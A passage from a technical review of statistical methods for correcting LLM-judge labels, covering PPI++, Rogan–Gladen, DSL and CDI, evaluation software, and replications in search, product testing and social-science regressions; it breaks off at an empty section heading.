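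The judge's scores did not rise when Balog and colleagues had a language model rewrite the passages, so the judge was not simply scoring AI-written text higher. More likely, rankers and judges make mistakes on the same passages. A language-model ranker puts some passages at the top that people would reject, and a similar judge then rates them as relevant. The test exaggerates the reversal somewhat, because it used the same human labels to build and score the perfect ranking. A second group of people would probably also have rated that ranking lower.

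The usual way to validate a judge, comparing its ranking of many systems with a human one, can miss a bias toward systems that resemble the judge. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight ranking models as judges, and each tended to give the highest scores to itself and its close relatives. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge put its own ranking first and the 13-billion-parameter model's second, while the 13-billion judge reversed that order. Yet when the same two judges ranked the dozens of systems submitted to TREC each year by average precision, their rankings agreed closely with the human ones (Kendall's τ of about 0.8 to 0.9). Agreement over a varied set of systems does not show that a judge can fairly compare two strong ones, especially if one resembles the judge.

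Validation on one metric may not hold for another either. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 search systems on Brazilian legal documents, using three language models as judges. The judges' rankings of the systems often agreed closely with the human ranking (τ above 0.90) on NDCG and on a metric based on the position of the first relevant result. They were less reliable on precision at 10, the type of metric that PRECISE estimates.

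Pinterest uses uncorrected judge labels for many search experiments but makes an exception for this risk. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model trained on 2.6 million human labels scores the top 25 results for the same queries in both arms of an experiment. Cheap labels allowed larger, stratified samples, which reduced the smallest detectable change from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less, mostly because of the stratification.

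Pinterest's metric cannot exceed 1, so a 0.25% change is at most 0.0025. The judge's average error on US queries was 0.005, twice that, so the comparison depends on the error being nearly the same in both arms. Wang and colleagues found that the error largely cancelled in paired comparisons. Pinterest still uses human labels for experiments that change the relevance ranking model, where the new ranker is most likely to alter the judge's errors.

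If a comparison could go wrong in this way, the team needs paired human labels, which cover the top K results from both systems on each sampled query. Old labels may not cover a new system's results. In Meng and colleagues' tests, 12–29% of the top ten results from Rank1, a newer family of rankers, had no human label, compared with less than 5% for RankLLaMA. Counting unlabelled results as irrelevant would penalise a system for finding documents that earlier systems missed.

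Comparing two systems' precision at K can take fewer labels than scoring each system separately, because results that appear in both lists cancel out. If two lists of four products share three, the difference in precision depends only on the two products that aren't shared, so humans need to label two products for that query instead of five. With DCG, a shared result cancels out only if both systems put it at the same rank.

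## Estimating an application's pass rate, and the software that does it

Teams most often use an LLM judge to mark an application's outputs pass or fail so they can report a pass rate. Several evaluation tools correct that rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator instead of PPI, using the judge's error rates to infer the true pass rate. This estimator is less precise than PPI and often less precise than the human labels alone. Its advantage is that teams can reuse old human labels after the application's pass rate has changed, as long as the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

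### Correcting with error rates

The Rogan–Gladen formula appeared earlier in terms of the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates. It is usually written with sensitivity, another name for the true-pass rate, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that the judge fails:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the chatbot example, humans passed 71 of the 100 labelled answers, and the judge passed 68 of those 71, so its sensitivity is 68/71, or 0.958. The judge failed 17 of the 29 answers that humans failed, so its specificity is 0.586. The judge passed 82% of the unlabelled answers. The corrected rate is (0.82 + 0.586 − 1)/(0.958 + 0.586 − 1), or about 0.75, compared with 0.73 from plain PPI.

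The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. It is also the fraction of a change in the true pass rate that appears in the judge's pass rate. Here J is 0.54, so if the chatbot's true pass rate rose by ten points, the judge's pass rate would rise by only 5.4 points.

Fiedler shows that the estimator can be rewritten in the same form as PPI++:

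estimate = human mean + (1/J) × (judge mean on unlabelled items − judge mean on labelled items)

Correcting with error rates is therefore the same as setting λ to 1/J. In the example, 1/J is 1.84, while plain PPI sets λ to 1 and the best value is about 0.64. For pass/fail verdicts, the best λ is at most 1 and 1/J is at least 1, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives any imperfect judge too much weight. Chen and colleagues prove that, for large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as plain PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen with any imperfect judge.

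The loss is large in the chatbot example, where the standard error is 0.062, compared with 0.045 for the human labels alone and 0.037 for PPI++. The 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.87. The effective sample size is about 54, so the team would have gotten a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

When judged items far outnumber labelled ones, the variance formulas imply that the Rogan–Gladen estimator's effective sample size is ρ² times that of PPI++. It is more precise than the human labels alone only if ρ² is above 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent condition for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. Both must be above about 85% if the true pass rate is 50%, and above about 93% if it is 90%. An application with a high pass rate therefore needs a more accurate judge for this correction to be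 worth using.

### When the judge barely separates good from bad

Dividing by J magnifies any sampling error in the numerator, and J has sampling error of its own because it is estimated from the human labels. The weaker judge in the chatbot example had 19 false passes and 10 false fails, which gives a J of about 0.20. The corrected rate is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.20, so the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to the maximum of 1. PPI++ reduces λ for a weak judge, and its standard error in this example is about 0.044.

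Values of J this low occur with strong models as judges. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. For each pair of models, they used human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 76–96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35–44 with plain PPI and 27–30 with PPI++. An ordinary interval from the same 41 to 49 human labels would be about 23–26 points wide, so adding the judges' labels appears not to have narrowed the interval, even with PPI++.

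In Fiedler's test on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the gap between the methods grows as J falls. The table gives estimates of Gemma 3 12B's accuracy, with 95% intervals. Both corrections used labelled answers from Gemma itself on a third of the questions.

| Subject and judge | J | True accuracy | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 73.8% | 71.0% | 73.9% (67–81) | 74.3% (71–78) |
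| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 73.8% | 77.6% | 72.0% (59–83) | 74.2% (70–78) |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 | 33.4% | 72.3% | 1.9% (0–38) | 37.0% (32–42) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 76.6% | 69.9% | 57.5% (0–100) | 80.6% (76–86) |

In law, the raw judge's estimate was more than twice the model's true accuracy, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate was near zero. The Rogan–Gladen interval contained the true accuracy in every row, but in biology it covered every possible value. The PPI++ estimate was within four points of the true accuracy in every row. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with their own intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low instead of choosing the estimator with the most favourable result.

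Lee and colleagues report better results for Rogan–Gladen. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time at every rate from 0 to 1. At most of those rates, intervals from the uncorrected judge almost never did. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena win rates for six models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. There, the intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time and were 18–27 percentage points wide. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so the judge probably faced easier choices than in Chen and colleagues' test. The intervals are valid in both studies, but the studies differ on whether they are narrow enough to use.

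### What knowing the error rates would be worth

Error-rate correction loses precision because the error rates have to be estimated. Shen and colleagues derive the precision a team could reach if it knew them exactly. Each unlabelled verdict would then be worth ρ² of a human label. The chatbot team's 1,000 verdicts would add the equivalent of about 380 labels to its 100, compared with 53 under PPI++.

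A mistake in error rates taken from an earlier study causes a bias that extra verdicts cannot remove. Shen and colleagues' own method instead restricts the error rates to a range, and finds the pass rate and error rates that make all the observed human and judge verdicts most probable. The range comes from the human-labelled sample and has a 75% probability of containing each rate, and it narrows as labels accumulate.

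Without the restriction, this maximum-likelihood method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. The restriction adds a little bias but removes more variance, mainly when labels are scarce. The reduction of up to 9% in squared error is roughly equivalent to 10% more labels. The larger reduction, about 30%, came from estimating how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, using a Llama 70B judge and separate error rates for answers grouped by the judge's confidence. The theory covers only fixed values for the error rates. The practical version uses ranges estimated from the same labels, and the evidence for it is experimental.

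### Reusing labels after the application changes

A team that releases a new version every week may want to reuse last month's human labels, but whether it can do so depends on what has changed.

Suppose the chatbot team uses its 100 old labels to correct the judge's scores on a new version. In one case the new version is much better, and the judge's error rates stay the same. In the other it is no better, but its bad answers are more convincing, so the judge wrongly passes 60% of them instead of 41%. Ignoring sampling error, the team would get these results:

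| What changed | True rate | Judge alone | PPI, λ = 1 | PPI++, λ ≈ 0.64 | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More good answers | 90% | 90% | 81% | 78% | 90% |
| More convincing bad answers | 71% | 85% | 76% | 74% | 81% |

As when RAG systems share labels, Rogan–Gladen is exactly right if only the pass rate changes, but further off than PPI if the judge's error rates change. When the error rates change, it multiplies the rise in the judge's pass rate by 1.84, which turns a 5-point rise into a 10-point error. PPI++ does worst when only the pass rate changes. It starts from the old human pass rate of 71% and, because λ is tuned for precision, moves only part of the way towards the new one.

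Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen for the first kind of change. In their simulation, the new data had a true pass rate of 50%, the labelled data had rates from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. But the simulation held the judge's error rates constant, which is the assumption most likely to fail when a team upgrades the underlying model. They also suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, which helps only if the team can identify what changes the judge's behaviour.

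The team cannot distinguish between the two cases from the judge's scores alone and needs some human labels from the new version. Once it has enough of those to measure the error rates, it can use PPI++ on them directly. Old labels are most useful for an interim figure between labelling rounds, reported with the assumption stated.

### Balanced labelled sets

Error-rate correction also works when the labelled set has a higher share of failures than the real data, because it measures sensitivity only on good outputs and specificity only on bad ones. To narrow the interval, Lee and colleagues label a pilot of about ten good and ten bad outputs, then choose how many more of each to add. For the chatbot, their rule would give about 41 bad answers and 59 good ones instead of 29 and 71.

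Nobody knows which answers are bad until a person has labelled them, so at a 29% failure rate the team would have to label about 141 random answers to find 41 bad ones. The procedure saves no labelling unless a collection of known failures already exists and the judge scores those failures the way it scores current ones.

A team might try to avoid this by using the sample described earlier, 50 answers that the judge passed and 50 that it failed. Sensitivity and specificity would both appear to be 85%, and the corrected rate would be (0.82 + 0.85 − 1)/0.70, or about 96%. Weighting each group by its real share, as before, gives 72% from the same labels.

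Published workflows recommend labelling equal numbers of passes and fails. *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents, calls for about 100 labelled outputs, half of each, even when the real data are skewed. The agent sets aside 10–20% of them for examples in the judge's prompt, uses 40–45% to improve the judge until its sensitivity and specificity both exceed 90%, and measures the final error rates once on the rest.

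Keeping the final set separate avoids the bias from tuning and correcting on the same labels, but it leaves only about 21 passes and 21 fails for the correction. If the true pass rate is 71% and the judge is right on 90% of passes and 90% of fails, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Estimating the pass rate precisely therefore takes more than the 100 labels with which the workflow can produce a good judge.

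### Software for corrected pass rates

The choice of package can determine which estimator a team uses. *judgy*, a small Python library from ai-evals-course, applies the Rogan–Gladen formula and bootstraps an interval, with 20,000 resamples by default. Using it would give the chatbot team a margin of 12 points instead of the 7 from PPI++.

| Package | What it estimates | What it needs | What it leaves out |
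|---|---|---|---|
| ppi-python | Means, medians, linear and logistic regression coefficients | Human labels, plus judge scores on labelled and unlabelled items | Paired and rank-based tests, correction for multiple comparisons |
| evalstats | Means, differences between conditions, nine hypothesis tests | A spreadsheet of scores, with at least 15 human labels per condition | Building the judge or the test set |
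| GLIDE's *Standard annotation budget* | A mean or pass rate with PPI++, effective sample size, a test against a threshold | Judge verdicts on every item and human labels on a random subset | An adjustment for non-random labelling in this estimator |
| judgy | A pass rate with Rogan–Gladen | Three lists of pass/fail verdicts and a judge better than chance | Ratings on a scale, comparisons between systems |
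| ARES | Three scores for retrieval-augmented generation | Documents, example questions, 50 or more human labels, a GPU | A tuned λ in the published method |

The developers of PPI wrote ppi-python. Its *Getting Started* page estimates the share of galaxies that are spirals from human labels and a model's predicted probabilities, and estimating a pass rate requires the same kinds of input. Arawjo notes that ppi-python does not choose a method automatically or adapt λ to small samples, both of which evalstats aims to do. A user gives evalstats one row per item and condition, and it selects an interval and a test to suit the type of data and the sample size. It can also report how much the results vary between repeated runs.

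GLIDE's tutorial is the closest to a routine product check. It simulates 2,200 customer conversations, 10% of which contain a hallucination, and an LLM judge that tends to miss the hallucinations. Humans label 200 randomly chosen conversations.

| Method | Estimated hallucination rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 5.5% | 4.6–6.5% |
| Human labels alone | 7.5% | 3.8–11.2% |
| PPI++ | 8.2% | 5.4–11.1% |

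The effective sample size is 328, as the planning formula predicts from the simulated correlation of 0.65. The gain also changes the conclusion of a one-sided test of whether the rate exceeds 5%. The p-value is 0.013 with PPI++ and 0.09 with the human labels alone. This is a single simulated sample, so it illustrates the calculation but gives little evidence of how often the correction would change a real decision.

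Other packages do narrower jobs. ppi_aipw implements the method from *Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference*, which first converts the judge's scores to the human scale. This helps when the relationship between judge and human scores is not a straight line. In simulations of such relationships with ratings from 1 to 3, Chen and colleagues also got narrower intervals than PPI++ by estimating the average human score separately for each rating. The R package pppower uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the number of unlabelled items and the effect the team wants to detect to calculate how many human labels a study needs. Another R package, ipd, supplies corrected estimates and standard errors for regressions and other analyses in which a model has predicted the outcome.

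Tools for running evaluations offer less. Arawjo found in September 2026 that two widely used ones, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, did not quantify uncertainty. Arawjo's earlier tool, ChainForge, drew bar charts without error bars. A guide to the open-source tool Phoenix, *Validating Evaluators (Python)*, includes a function for the Rogan–Gladen correction, but the function treats the error rates as known and returns a single number. For the weaker chatbot judge, it would return 0.81 without indicating that the interval covers more than half the scale. Teams whose tools report only raw pass rates can export the verdicts and use one of the packages above.

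### Cutting false flags at MagicSchool

Some teams use judges to find failures rather than to measure how common they are, and the two purposes can call for different changes to the judge. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools that millions of teachers use. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, a truncated answer or poor handling of a student's safety. Analysts review the flagged outputs and decide whether to change the product.

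The judges had raised more false alarms than the analysts could handle. Over six months they made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures, and a second LLM judge disagreed with 94% of the flags. In one incident, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not changed. A fixed human-labelled sample would have revealed the cause quickly, because the upgraded judge would have failed answers that people had already passed.

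The team did not use a statistical correction. It made three changes to the judges:

- **Repeated runs:** most judges now grade an output up to three, four or five times, and flag it only if every run fails it.
- **Different models:** the team chose a judge model for each kind of failure.
- **Softer instructions:** many judges now fail an output only for a clear or pervasive problem.

The team tested the changes on 2,482 synthetic cases. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and false flags fell by 99%. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The judges also flagged all 570 severe failures in a separate test set that the team had written.

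These results measure the quality of the flags but don't give the product's failure rate, because nobody checked a random sample of the outputs that the judges passed. The benchmark suggests that such a check would find missed failures. Correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so either the old judges had passed some real failures or the two reviews applied different standards. The reviews did differ, since the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags but examined all the later ones by hand.

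The severe cases do not fill this gap, since the team dropped borderline examples from that set. Requiring unanimous runs has little effect on detecting failures that the judge always catches, but it greatly reduces detection of subtler ones. If a judge catches a moderate failure 80% of the time and its runs are independent, five unanimous runs would catch it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this trade-off because the flags feed an offline review, and say that the design would not suit front-line moderation. They also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases on which they report results, so the flag rate on new cases could be higher.

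The judge for shallow answers shows why a pass rate needs human labels. It failed 54.7% of the benchmark cases before the changes and 0.12% afterwards, so the reported pass rate on identical outputs would have risen from 45% to 99.9%. The review of the flags suggests that the later figure is much closer to the true rate, but it cannot show how many shallow answers the new judge misses.

Measuring that would take many labels, because the failures are rare. If people reviewed 300 randomly chosen passes and found no failures, the true failure rate among passes could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews with no failures found. PPI would still require many labels, since a random sample of 100 outputs would probably contain none of the failures that the correction depends on.

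## Running regressions on text labelled by a model

Social scientists use LLM judges to label large collections of text. A judge might label thousands of politicians' tweets as civil or uncivil, and the researcher then estimates how common incivility is, or whether it differs between parties. For the second question, researchers usually use a regression, which gives each variable a coefficient for how the outcome changes with it while the others stay fixed. A judge can get the overall share of uncivil tweets exactly right and still produce a wrong coefficient for party if its errors differ between the parties.

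### How errors create, hide or reverse a difference

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 tweets from each of two parties and gets 900 right for each party. The table shows the worst case at this 90% accuracy, where a party's 100 errors are either all false positives (civil tweets labelled uncivil) or all false negatives.

| Effect of the errors | True uncivil share (A, B) | Errors for A | Errors for B | Judge's uncivil share (A, B) |
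|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a difference | 30%, 30% | 100 false positives | 100 false negatives | 40%, 20% |
| Hide a difference | 40%, 20% | 100 false negatives | 100 false positives | 30%, 30% |
| Reverse a difference | 35%, 25% | 100 false negatives | 100 false positives | 25%, 35% |

The judge's overall share is the correct 30% in every row, but in the first row its labels show a 20-point gap that does not exist. That gap is about ten standard errors, so it would almost certainly be statistically significant.

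If the judge's error rates were the same for both parties, it would understate the gap but not reverse it.

Voting among several judges reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements to compare their tone on Facebook and television. The true coefficient was 1.314. When the regression used a majority vote of the three most accurate labels, the estimate was off by 0.186 on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 1.8% of the time. With 15 labels, the bias fell to 0.085 and coverage rose to 54%. Errors in the simulated labels were independent, which favours voting, but real judges often fail on the same texts.

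Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) reach a similar conclusion for economics in *Large Language Models*. In their framework, researchers must combine the model's labels with a validation sample to get a valid estimate.

### How DSL corrects a regression

Egami and three other colleagues introduced design-based supervised learning (DSL) in 2023. It works in five steps:

1. An LLM judge labels every text.
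2. The researcher sets each text's chance of going to a human labeller, draws the sample and records the chances. They can differ between texts, but none can be zero.
3. A statistical model learns from the human-labelled sample to predict the human label from the judge's label and other known variables. It can combine several judges. Each text's prediction comes from a version trained without that text, which avoids the bias from training and correcting on the same labels.
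4. Each text gets a corrected value. For a text that no human labelled, this is just the prediction. For the others, it is:

   corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

5. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected values of all the texts, with standard errors that reflect how much those values vary.

Suppose the prediction is the judge's label. The judge labels a tweet uncivil (1), a human labels it civil (0), and the tweet had a 0.1 chance of selection for human labelling. Its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1, or −9.

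A tweet's true label can't be −9, but the average is still correct because that value also corrects for similar tweets that nobody checked. Of ten tweets that the judge wrongly labels 1, a human would label one on average. That tweet gets −9 and the other nine keep the judge's label of 1, so the ten values add up to 0, as ten correct labels would.

The same reasoning applies to a linear regression. Its coefficients are weighted sums of the outcomes, and the weights depend only on the explanatory variables. If each text's corrected value is right on average, the coefficients are too, even if the judge treats one party more harshly than another.

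The correction adds variance. If a wrong label has a 0.1 chance of selection, its corrected value is −9 when selected and 1 otherwise, which gives a variance of 9. With a 0.5 chance, the values would be −1 and 1, and the variance would be 1. When the judge makes few errors, most corrected values stay close to the human labels.

When every text has the same chance of selection, the average of the corrected values is the plain PPI estimate, with the judge's scores averaged over all items. DSL can also handle unequal chances, so it would correctly weight the chatbot sample of 50 answers that the judge had passed and 50 that it had failed, for which plain PPI gave a misleading estimate.

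Corrected values cannot replace the labels in every analysis. Ordinary software for logistic regression, which models yes/no outcomes, rejects an outcome of −9. If the label is a predictor, the extra noise in the corrected values would bias the coefficient even though the values are right on average. The general version of DSL, as Egami and Shin describe it, therefore corrects each text's contribution to the equations that determine the coefficients. It first computes the contribution from the predicted label. If a human also labelled the text, it subtracts this from the contribution computed from the human label, divides the difference by the text's chance of being selected for human labelling, and adds the result.

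DSL makes no assumption about the judge's errors, but it relies on the human labels. A poor definition causes a problem similar to the one Chew and Williams showed when labellers share the same mistakes. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates a regression in which the codebook, the written definition that labellers follow, covers only some kinds of protest. The DSL estimate remains biased even as the model's labelling errors approach zero.

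### What DSL changed on real data

The first tests of DSL covered 18 datasets, 17 of them from *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023). In that benchmark, prompted models reached fair agreement with human labellers but rarely matched classifiers trained for the task. Across the 18 datasets, DSL gave valid confidence intervals, and its typical error was comparable to that of methods that aim only for accurate predictions.

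More recently, researchers have tested DSL on published studies in which people had labelled every text. They hid most of the human labels and checked whether DSL recovered the original coefficient.

**Complaints about Chinese officials.** Egami and Shin re-ran a 2018 study of whether local officials conceal online complaints from their superiors. The regression estimates how the odds that officials report a complaint to their superiors differ when it accuses prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. With expert labels for all 1,412 complaints, the coefficient was −1.039, or odds 65% lower. Uncorrected labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 gave coefficients from −1.869 to −0.388, or odds between 85% and 32% lower, although the three models had similarly high accuracy. DSL with 500 expert labels gave −1.279, or odds 72% lower.

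The sign of the estimated effect never changed, but its size depended heavily on the choice of model. Over 500 resamples, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the benchmark 15–57% of the time, compared with 98% for DSL. Egami and Shin's new method, which uses three or more models and no expert labels, gave an estimate of −0.844, with 86% coverage. It assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true label and features of the text, and coverage below 95% suggests that this was only roughly true here.

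**Incivility in Congress.** Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, re-ran a 2023 study of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. With human labels, Republicans were less uncivil than Democrats after adjusting for chamber and gender. All ten combinations of generative model and prompt that they tried gave the opposite result, and eight of these results were statistically significant.

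DSL brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the benchmark. These estimates are probably averages over repeated samples, because the intervals from single samples were much wider. The table gives the average width of the 95% interval for the party coefficient.

| Labels used | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Human labels for every tweet | 0.08 |
| Human labels for 10%, no judge | 0.25 |
| Human labels for 10%, DSL with the best judge | 0.30 |
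| Human labels for 10%, DSL with the worst judge | 0.46 |

With a tenth of the tweets labelled by people, DSL would typically detect a party difference only if it exceeded 15 points with the best judge or 23 points with the worst. The correction removed a false result, but the researcher could easily miss a real difference (a Type II error).

Adding the judge's labels also made the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. Based on the interval widths, DSL with the best judge was about as precise as using 70% of the human labels alone. With the worst judge, which mislabelled 48% of the tweets, the figure was about 30%. A tuned λ, or a prediction step that learned to discount such labels, should have prevented most of this loss, so the loss probably came from how the correction used the judge's labels.

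Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose combining three open-weight models into one prediction. This made the intervals 23% narrower than with the best single judge, but still about as wide as those from the human labels alone, so it saved no labels. The method also used human labels on a separate half of the data to learn how to weight the models. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on the task, matched the benchmark without any correction, but in this test it was trained on 90% of the human labels at a time, far more than the 10–20% available to DSL.

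**Threats in the news and negative advertising.** In two other datasets that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera reanalysed, the errors changed the size of the coefficients but caused no comparable reversal. One study measured how the share of articles conveying a political threat changed over time. The best generative model nearly reproduced the benchmark trend, while others overstated or understated it. The other study examined whether incumbents run fewer or more negative advertisements. The best models were again close to the benchmark, and others overstated the effect. DSL corrected the estimates in both cases and widened the intervals.

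A researcher with only a small labelled sample could not have known which uncorrected model to trust. RoBERTa was accurate on the tweets but slightly overstated the trend in the news data, where GPT-5.5 did better.

Studies that apply DSL to a new research question are harder to find. Farrag (2026) used it as a secondary check in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, which tests whether code reviewers more often point to existing code outside a proposed change when the repository is larger. Fixed rules, not an LLM, labelled 92,042 comments on changes written by AI agents. In the main, uncorrected estimate, the odds of such a reference rise by 35% (interval 15–59%) for every tenfold increase in the number of code files.

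The rules miss many references, and Farrag acknowledges that the validation cannot show how the miss rate changes with repository size. If the rules miss fewer references in large repositories, that alone could produce an apparent rise. The first table illustrates the same problem, with party in place of repository size.

### How CDI chooses the texts to label

Confidence-driven inference (CDI) has humans label more of the texts that the judge is likely to get wrong. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, using GPT-4o as the main judge.

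The judge first labels a text, for example as polite or impolite, and then, in response to a second prompt, gives the probability that its label is correct. The researcher fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's squared error from this stated probability, and updates the model after every 50 or 100 human labels. Each text's chance of selection for human labelling is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, scaled to fit the budget.

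Suppose a researcher has 2,000 texts and can afford 400 human labels. The predicted squared error is 0.04 for each of the 1,000 texts on which the judge is confident and 0.36 for each of the other 1,000. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, so a text in the second group should be three times as likely to go to a human. The probabilities are therefore 0.1 and 0.3, which gives about 100 labels from the first group and 300 from the second.

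Left unweighted, this sample would make the judge look worse than it is. CDI avoids that in the same way as DSL, by dividing each human correction by the text's chance of selection:

corrected value = λ × judge label + (human label − λ × judge label) / chance of selection

A text that no human labelled gets only the first term. A correction from the confident group counts ten times, and one from the unsure group about 3.3 times. For a regression, CDI applies the same weighting to each text's contribution to the loss the regression minimises.

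In this example, with λ = 1, choosing texts for human labelling by the judge's confidence would reduce the variance added by the judge's errors by 25% compared with giving every text a 0.2 chance of being chosen. If the confidence scores were backwards, with most of the judge's errors in the "confident" group, the same rule would roughly double that variance. The estimate would still be unbiased, but it could be less precise than one from an ordinary random sample of human labels. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Tuning λ protects against bad labels from the judge but does not correct for a bad choice of texts.

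### Results for politeness, stance and political bias

Gligorić and colleagues tested CDI on three collections of text that people had already labelled:

- **Politeness:** how hedging, or words such as "we", relate to whether people find an online request polite (5,480 texts).
- **Stance:** whether headlines with words such as "proven" or "expert" are more likely to agree that global warming is a serious concern (2,300 texts).
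- **Political bias:** what share of news articles lean left or right (2,000 texts).

The table gives results with 500 human labels, averaged over 100 trials. The intervals had a target coverage of 90%. "Random selection" is a version that chooses texts at random and fixes λ at 1. The last column converts CDI's gain into label savings.

| Quantity | Coverage, judge alone | Coverage, CDI | Gain in effective sample size, random selection | Gain in effective sample size, CDI | Labels saved by CDI |
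|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and hedging | 52% | 95% | −17% | 30% | 23% |
| Politeness and "we" | 69% | 94% | −8% | 319% | 76% |
| Stance and affirming words | 0% | 96% | 14% | 103% | 51% |
| Share leaning left | 2% | 97% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Share leaning right | 90% | 91% | 61% | 64% | 39% |

In the stance study, the correction reversed the direction of the result. According to the human labels, headlines with affirming words were less likely to agree that global warming is a serious concern. According to GPT-4o's labels alone, they were more likely to agree. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people more on this task (κ = 0.57) than on political bias (0.43) or politeness (0.39).

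The paper's headline claim is a saving of over 25% in human labels in each of the three studies. This is based on how many human labels CDI needed to match 1,000 labels without a judge, which ranged from about 250 for "we" to 750 for the share leaning left. The smallest saving, for the share leaning left, is a little lower at other sample sizes, at 23% with 500 labels and 20% with 1,000.

The largest gains are less certain. For the stance study, another table in the paper gives a gain of 43%, not 103%, with the same number of labels. For hedging, a further table gives a gain of 248% with 1,100 labels, but the gain with 500 labels was only 30%, and labelling more of the texts should normally reduce the gain.

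### Where the savings come from

CDI both chooses the texts and tunes λ, while the random-selection version does neither. The difference between their results therefore overstates the value of choosing texts. A version with random selection and a tuned λ would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one. Gligorić and colleagues also describe the random-selection version as a full test of DSL, but it omits the step that learns to predict the human label.

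The political bias results come closest to isolating the effect of the correction. For the share leaning right, plain correction of a random sample saved 38% of the labels, and CDI raised this to 39%. For the share leaning left, CDI raised the saving from 17% to 23%.

A further test on the stance data suggests that the confidence scores added little there. Gligorić and colleagues added random noise to the scores until they no longer reliably separated right labels from wrong ones. With 500 human labels, the gain in effective sample size fell only from 43% to 41%, while random selection with λ = 1 produced a 3% loss. Gligorić and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to tuning λ. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that targeted labelling often did no better than simpler designs.

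In the politeness studies, CDI also gained from giving a higher chance of selection to texts that would have more influence on the coefficient for hedging or "we". A researcher can do this without an LLM. Suppose a tenth of the texts contain "we". A random sample of 500 would include about 50 of them, while a sample of 250 texts with "we" and 250 without would estimate the difference in politeness about as precisely as 1,390 random labels, a gain of 178% from the choice of sample alone. The 319% gain for "we" was relative to a random human-only sample, so more of it may have come from this choice of texts than from GPT-4o.

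Researchers who know which variable they will study should therefore first sample enough texts at each of its values. They can then apply DSL, or CDI's correction with a tuned λ, to that sample. Choosing texts by the judge's confidence is worth the extra work only if a pilot shows that the confidence scores predict errors.

Later methods set a text's chance of selection differently. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) covers questions on which people from different backgrounds may reasonably disagree, and estimates each demographic group's average rating separately. It predicts the model's error from the annotators' demographics, then collects more human ratings from the groups whose ratings the model predicts least accurately. A single overall correction could hide large differences in how well the model represents each group.

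*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* presents a method that also chooses texts adaptively and lets a researcher stop labelling at any time. The paper uses it to estimate the share of news headlines containing misinformation, with three inexpensive judges, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The method needed 616 human labels to narrow the 95% interval to a width of 10 percentage points, 17% fewer than the 742 needed by the best competing method. However, being able to stop at any time requires more labels. The true share was 55%, so a researcher who fixed the sample size in advance would need only about 380 random human labels, and no judge, for an ordinary interval of the same width.

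## Checking whether correction beats human labels alone

A team that corrects a judge already has human labels that it could analyse without the judge. This analysis needs no extra data, so any report of a corrected result should include it. Two large studies have compared the two approaches for regressions, with conflicting results. In one, human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than DSL or CDI. In the other, correction usually brought the coefficients closer to the truth.

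### Wrong conclusions in 37 labelling tasks

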